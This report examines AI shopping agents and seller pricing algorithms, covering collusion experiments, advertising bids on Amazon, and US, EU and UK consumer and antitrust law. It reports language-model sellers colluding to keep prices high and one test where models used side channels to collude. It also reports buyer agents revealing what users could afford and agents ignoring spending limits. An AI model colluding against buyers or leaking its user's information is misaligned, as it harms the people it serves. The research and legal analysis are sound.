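When more buyers have agents, undercutting wins more customers, but a price war also costs sellers more. These effects nearly cancel out, so the patience needed for collusion barely changes. But sellers have more at stake. If no buyers are loyal, competition would bring the price down to $60, so successful collusion takes far more from buyers than it did when most of them weren't comparing prices.

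Bichler and colleagues found similar results. Some pairs of language-model sellers kept prices high even though every buyer in the market chose the cheapest seller.

How quickly rivals react matters more. Posted prices are already easy to watch. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers can look up current and past prices on Amazon automatically, so AI buyers add little to what rivals can see there. AI buyers could even make price cuts harder to see if shops gave them private offers in a conversation or at checkout. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, limiting one seller's view of prices cut the mark-up from 22% to 7%. But an agent that shows one shop's private offer to a rival to get a better deal also reveals the price cut to that rival.

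Agents that wait for a lower price, like Fu and Hu's, could make undercutting more tempting. Suppose 200 such agents are waiting for a pair of headphones to fall to $110. A shop that drops its price to $110 could sell to all of them within minutes, before a rival that checks prices hourly notices. It would make $10,000, more than its share of three weeks of collusive profit. Some of these buyers would have come to the shop later anyway, so the gain is smaller than that. No experiment appears to have tested this.

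### When many buyers use the same agent

Collusion is easier when a seller can work out why its sales have fallen. If demand is noisy, the seller can't easily tell a rival's secret price cut from an ordinary drop in demand. Buyers who use the same agent, such as Muse, may respond to a price in much the same way. A seller that knows how Muse responds could then infer from its own sales that a rival has secretly cut its price, and punish the rival for it.

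But a shared agent can also cause sudden shifts in demand, like those Allouah and colleagues saw after a model update. A seller might mistake such a shift for the effect of a rival's secret price cut and start a price war. Uniform demand could therefore make collusion easier between updates but disrupt it when one arrives. This is an inference from how the buyers behave, since Allouah and colleagues didn't let sellers collude.

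An agent provider with many users could also try to break collusion on purpose. *Agentic AI* (2025) describes two airlines whose pricing agents face travellers' purchasing agents. Collusion survives in one scenario but not in the other, where one airline undercuts its rival and the purchasing agents notice but don't immediately move all their travellers to the cheaper airline. This could unsettle the high prices over time, plausibly because the rival loses fewer customers at first and so has less reason to start a price war.

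The scenario requires agents to make some travellers pay the higher fare today so that everyone's fares fall later, although each of those travellers would be better off with an agent that bought the cheaper ticket. A provider with about half of all agent orders, as Meta has, could perhaps coordinate this, but it would be sacrificing some users for others. *Agentic AI* also assumes that agents plan further ahead than people do, but the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market often accepted the first offer they received.

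A simpler approach is for buyer agents to refuse high prices. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations so that a monopolist lowers its price. Sellers that collude perfectly behave like a monopolist, so the same approach should work against them. If an agent never recommended headphones above $90, and enough people followed its advice, two colluding shops would have to choose between charging $90 and losing those customers. If the shops kept charging $120, a user who values the headphones at $150 would miss out on a worthwhile purchase.

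### Search costs and advertising on Amazon

Pricing software can also lower prices, depending on how hard buyers search. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers that each chose a price and a bid for the sponsored slot at the top of the search results.

When buyers look at only the first few products, competing sellers bid a lot to be listed there, which raises their costs and therefore their prices. Sellers would all save money by bidding less, and the programs that set their bids and prices learned to do so. Suppose advertising adds $12 to the $60 cost of a pair of headphones. With a price elasticity of 3, the most profitable price is $72 × 1.5, or $108. If both sellers learn to bid low and advertising costs only $2, the price falls to $93. Learning programs also tend to raise prices directly,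 but when search costs were high, the saving on ads had a larger effect.

Zhao and Berman then looked for this pattern in Amazon data on more than 2,000 search terms and 2 million products. They used changes in sales as products moved up and down the results to estimate how much effort searching took, and used how sellers' prices moved together to estimate algorithm use. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports their estimate that about a third of sellers used algorithms. Algorithm use was more strongly associated with lower prices where searching took more effort. In slides for an earlier version, Zhao reported that algorithms could lower prices in 52% of the markets for electronics search terms.

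The Amazon result fits the theory, but it's a correlation. The method could count sellers as using algorithms when their prices move together for another reason, such as a shared supplier.

The shoppers in this study were ordinary Amazon customers, so any conclusion about AI buyers is an inference. If an agent could read every listing with very little effort, sellers would have little reason to bid for the top slot, whether or not they used learning programs. Buyers would then benefit from cheaper advertising even without the programs. The programs would have no advertising costs left to cut, so their remaining effect would be to raise prices. On this reasoning, thorough AI buyers make sellers' learning programs more harmful, though prices might still be lower than when people did the searching.

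Many agents aren't so thorough. In Li and colleagues' largest catalogue, even GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first page of results, as an impatient shopper might. Sellers would still pay for the top slot to reach such an agent, and their algorithms could still lower prices by bidding less for it.

A ranking's effect on prices also depends on its goal. *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, from the UW Foster School of Business, describes simulations of sellers' pricing algorithms, based partly on Expedia hotel bookings. Ranking products to increase demand pushed sellers to compete on price, while ranking them to serve sellers' profits helped keep prices high. An AI buyer that chooses for its user takes over much of the ranking's role, so an agent that looks for the best deal should also push sellers to compete on price, though a provider that earns a percentage of each sale has less reason to build such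 an agent.

### What has anyone seen in a real market?

There is no documented case of sellers colluding against AI buyers in a real market. One would be unlikely this early because agents still place so few orders, and Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too new to have produced large-scale public data.

The real cases involve human buyers. Besides the German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes an ordinary cartel of UK poster retailers, who agreed to fix their prices on Amazon and used simple pricing programs to carry out the agreement. Zhao and Berman also cite Musolff (2022) on repricing programs in online retail. These programs moved prices in cycles, much like the pricebots that Greenwald and Kephart simulated, and led competitors to raise their prices.

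Some of the conditions for collusion are becoming more common. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, though adoption alone is not evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues also cite a test by Andon Labs (2026) in which language models that could communicate by means other than prices used those means to collude. If shops' sales agents start exchanging messages with buyers' agents, and possibly with one another, experiments that allow communication only through prices may understate the risk of collusion.

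High prices for agents wouldn't prove collusion. A shop might charge agents more because their users care less about price, or because it pays the agent's provider a commission. The study of German petrol stations could separate collusion from better pricing partly because some stations had no competitors and some had competitors without the software. A similar study of AI buyers would need markets where agents are common and others where they are rare, with the same products and sellers in both.

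## Does the law protect a buyer whose agent is overcharged or deceived?

The law usually protects the buyer if the seller's conduct would also have been illegal towards a person shopping without an agent. Protection is much weaker when a page misleads only software or when a shop openly charges a personalised price. When sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so, buyers have almost no protection in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom.

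### A page that misleads the agent but not a person

Suppose a shop offers headphones for $120, with the word "Refurbished" next to the price. A person would see the word, but the agent's software crops it out, and the agent buys the headphones as new.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A reasonable person would have seen the word, so the page probably isn't deceptive. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. People who shop through agents might count as such a group, but no court appears to have decided this.

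A practice can also be unfair without misleading anyone, if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This fits a shop that deliberately puts the word where agents will miss it. The shop would argue that the user could have looked at the page before approving the order. That defence is reasonable while people approve each purchase, but weaker if they let agents buy alone.

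EU law has a similar gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A consumer must be a natural person, so software can't be one. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that the law protects consumers, but not their agents, from dark patterns. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also uses the average consumer as its benchmark.

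Most tricks that work on agents also work on people, which narrows the gap in legal protection. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people missed more than half of the preselected extras. A regulator can act against such a page by showing its effect on people, without mentioning agents. Pages that a shop has tuned to one model or shows only to agents are harder cases. An investigator with an ordinary browser might never see the agent-only pages.

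The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*. But its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, is for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. Under this guidance, a shop is responsible for its AI sales agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent (summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026). The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover (Ashurst, *Free agent?*). None of this settles whether a web page can break the law by misleading only a buyer's agent.

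### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones on dark patterns.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act already prohibits deceptive interfaces, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law. Article 10 of the new proposal would cover every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would prohibit designs likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers", so it might not cover a page that deceives only an agent.

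A blacklist of ten deceptive designs may be more useful to agents' users. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says the ten include fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse an offer. A regulator wouldn't have to show how a blacklisted design affects the average consumer.

The proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough when AI agents or personalised prices are involved. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, so they can't help anyone before the end of 2027.

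### Hidden fees and pre-ticked boxes

Rules about specific pricing practices already help agents, because they apply whether or not the buyer understood the page.

The US Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, in force since 12 May 2025, requires a seller that shows a price to show the total, including every mandatory fee, but it covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. A hotel can leave taxes out of the displayed total if it gives the final amount before the guest agrees to pay. The rule therefore wouldn't have helped much in de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' study, where the resort's page didn't mention tax. The federal rule doesn't cover headphones, but California has required most sellers to include mandatory fees in advertised prices since July 2024.

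The UK's rule is broader. Under the 2024 Act, an offer for almost any product must include the charges the buyer can't avoid. Leaving them out is unfair even if nobody can show that it changed a purchase.

EU and UK buyers can also reclaim payments for extras added through pre-ticked boxes. Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a shop to get the consumer's express consent to any extra payment, and a box that the consumer has to untick doesn't count as consent. UK regulations from 2013 contain the same rule. If an agent overlooks a pre-ticked box for $10 damage cover, the user can get the $10 back. Few people would bother for that amount, but an agent could send the request.

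### A price based on what the agent revealed

Alavi and Nozari's travelling consultant had a limit of $200, but the seller's side estimated $260 from the agent's conversation. Suppose a shop's software uses such a conversation to quote the consultant $180 for headphones that it sells to others for $120.

No general federal law in the United States prohibits pricing based on a buyer's personal data. The FTC has studied the practice but hasn't banned it. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a notice beside such a price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A federal judge dismissed a retail association's free-speech challenge in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation.

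Under the New York law, personal data includes any data that a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The consultant's $180 price would probably need the notice if the agent had signed in to the user's account. If the agent shopped as a guest, the shop could argue that it didn't know whose trips the agent was describing. A higher price for all agents probably wouldn't need the notice, because it doesn't depend on data about an individual.

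The notice doesn't show how much more the user is paying, and the New York law doesn't require an agent to pass the notice on to them. But an agent could use the notice better than a person could, by checking the price again as a guest or trying another shop.

Bills introduced in 2025 in California (AB 446) and Colorado (HB25-1264) aimed to restrict the use of surveillance data in pricing, rather than just require a label.

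Since May 2022, EU sellers have had to tell online buyers when a price has been personalised by automated decision-making. They also need a legal basis for using personal data to do this. The UK had left the EU by then and has no equivalent rule, but data protection law applies there, and hiding the fact that a price is personalised could still be a misleading omission.

Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some personalized prices that are likely to cause harm, but only if the shop can be reasonably sure that it is dealing with a child or a vulnerable person. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the shop wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. If an agent mentions its user's age or a recent bereavement, that might make the shop sure enough for the ban to apply. The ban wouldn't protect a user just because the agent reveals that they are a wealthy consultant,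 since that wouldn't count as a vulnerability.

### Can buyers use these rights to bargain?

Disclosure may help buyers who expect to return to the same seller. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) offered to sell 1,207 people a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Participants learned only at the start of their last round that it was the last, so Porat could compare people who expected another offer with people who had no reason to hold out for a lower price.

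In the second round, 45% of people playing their last round bought the card, compared with 31% and 27% in two groups that expected to continue. The rate was 25% in a group that had also read a notice saying their decisions might affect later prices. Nobody seemed to bargain in the first round, even with the notice, so people had to see the price move before they acted.

Suppose someone values the card at $8 and every round is a real purchase. If they buy whenever the price is $8 or less, they pay $7, then $8, refuse at $9 and buy again at $8, for a total gain of $1. If they refuse twice and then buy at $5 and $6, they gain $5 but have turned down two purchases worth making.

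Such refusals were common in the experiment. In the second round, 55% of people with the notice turned down a card priced at or below what they later said it was worth to them. Among people without the notice who were playing their last round, 24% did so. Porat doesn't claim that bargaining makes everyone better off.

Two other groups could also hide a decision to buy or refuse from the algorithm, either by blocking its collection or by deleting it afterwards, and the price then stayed the same. The person in the example could refuse once, then buy three times at $6 and delete each purchase, gaining $6 in total and missing only one purchase. Participants tended to keep refusals on record and hide purchases, but not reliably. About 80% of all decisions stayed on record, although nobody who had just bought the card could benefit from leaving the purchase on record before another round.

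An agent could follow that rule without mistakes. But the gift-card algorithm was very simple, and participants had to look at a short, clear notice before they could continue. A real shop might change its prices for many other reasons. If thousands of agents refused just to get a discount, the shop's software could learn to give refusals little weight. The tactic also doesn't help a user who buys one pair of headphones and never comes back.

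### High prices without an agreement

In the previous section's example, two shops charge $120 for headphones because each expects a price war if it undercuts the other. They haven't communicated, so they probably haven't broken the law.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). One reason is that every sensible shop considers its rivals' prices, including when it cuts its own. Another is that tacit collusion is hard to remedy. A court can order two managers to stop discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order a shop to ignore a price on a public website. If it ordered the shop to charge less, it would have to set a price for the headphones and revise it whenever costs changed.

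EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case (2016), a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be liable unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. A company may still adapt to what it sees its competitors do. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has much the same prohibition.

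Language models may leave better evidence than older pricing programs because they can write down their plans. Fish and colleagues found such notes about avoiding price wars. But a note by one shop's model about its own prices doesn't prove that the other shop agreed to anything.

The boundary is harder to draw when sellers share pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Las Vegas hotels hadn't restrained trade just by licensing the same pricing software, where they didn't pool confidential information through it. Soon afterwards, California amended its antitrust law with AB 325, which since 1 January 2026 has applied to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more businesses that draws on competitors' data to influence prices.

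| What the sellers do | US federal law | California since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop's own software learns to avoid price cuts | Legal without an agreement | Same |
| Both shops independently choose the same pricing tool | Probably legal if they don't pool confidential data | Probably legal, but a lawsuit can get started more easily |
| Both shops agree to follow the tool's prices | Illegal | Illegal, with an explicit ban on using the tool this way |
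| A marketplace coerces sellers into using its tool's price | Depends on whether the pressure amounts to an agreement or breaks another antitrust rule | Illegal if the tool is a common pricing algorithm |

Plaintiffs in California can start a lawsuit more easily because their complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the sellers. They still have to make an illegal arrangement plausible, and later prove it. The coercion rule changes the substance of the law more, because it can apply even if the sellers never agreed with one another. It doesn't cover the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which learned to keep prices high by themselves.

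The need for an agreement could also protect a buyer's agent that resists high prices. If Meta decided on its own that Muse should never recommend headphones above $90, it would probably be acting independently, like a shop that sets its own price. Agreeing with OpenAI to impose the same limit would be much riskier legally.

### Who answers for a bad purchase?

If the agent simply chooses badly, the user normally has to pay. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 52 US states and territories, covers purchases by an "electronic agent", a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person has read the terms.

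An employer can sometimes reject a deal made by a human assistant who ignored instructions, because the assistant may have lacked the authority to make it. But US agency law has traditionally treated software as a tool of the person using it, a view that helped Perplexity when Amazon sued it. If an agent ignores its user's $150 limit, the shop can therefore probably treat the order as the user's own. The uniform law lets people cancel some mistaken orders, but only if the individual made the error and the seller's automated system gave them no chance to correct it.

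EU and UK buyers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent, the user or the shop made the mistake. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, which are among the more expensive things an agent might get wrong.

A seller is responsible if it sends something other than what it advertised, and an American who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge with the card company. *Consumer Agents* (2026), by Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, puts the number of disputed card payments in North America at about 109 million in 2024, more than the number of cases in all federal and state courts combined. A dispute is much less likely to help if the product matches its description and the agent merely overpaid.

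The law is least settled on the agent provider's responsibility. The provider is responsible for its own deception, for example if it promises neutral advice and secretly favours sponsors. The EU's blacklist also bans undisclosed payments for a higher rank in search results. The provider's responsibility for honest mistakes is less clear. UK consumers can expect a paid service to be provided with reasonable care and skill, and EU law gives consumers remedies for digital services that don't perform as promised. Either rule might apply if an agent repeatedly ignores a spending limit, but neither guarantees the best price.

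The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help a user who overpays.

### Van Loo's case for helping the helper

Van Loo argues that US consumer law has the wrong structure for these problems. In the 1930s Congress gave legal support to those who represented workers and investors, such as unions and stockbrokers, but its consumer legislation dealt only with the buyer and the seller. That made sense when few people could afford help with ordinary shopping, but software has made such help cheap.

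His remedy would require large sellers to give agents access to product information and, with the user's permission, to the user's purchase history. Agents would owe users stronger duties, possibly including a duty of loyalty like the one investment advisers owe their clients. The access requirement addresses cases such as PriceZombie, a price-comparison app that reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days when Amazon withdrew its data feed. The reason for the stronger duties is that people trust an agent more than they trust a shop and often can't judge the agent's work.

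Some evidence supports both access and advice. Israel required retail stores to publish machine-readable prices, and a study found that prices fell by 4% to 5% within two years, although it couldn't establish exactly why. In an experiment by Van Loo and co-authors, gradually revealed fees led people to overpay for gift cards by up to about 13%. A digital agent that offered advice and a link to a better deal halved the average overcharge. Neither result shows what happens once sellers adapt to AI agents that can buy.

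Porat would give buyers control over what the seller knows, which Porat's participants used to bargain for themselves. Van Loo doubts that most people can protect themselves this way and would instead give a helper the information it needs. Porat's results partly support that doubt, since many participants left purchases on record when deleting them would have been free. An agent could exercise buyers' data rights for them.

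But Van Loo's agent would also hold the user's purchase history, which a seller would like to know. The agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment took no commission and still revealed what their users could afford. To prevent this, a duty of loyalty would have to cover what an agent tells the seller as well as ban secret payments.
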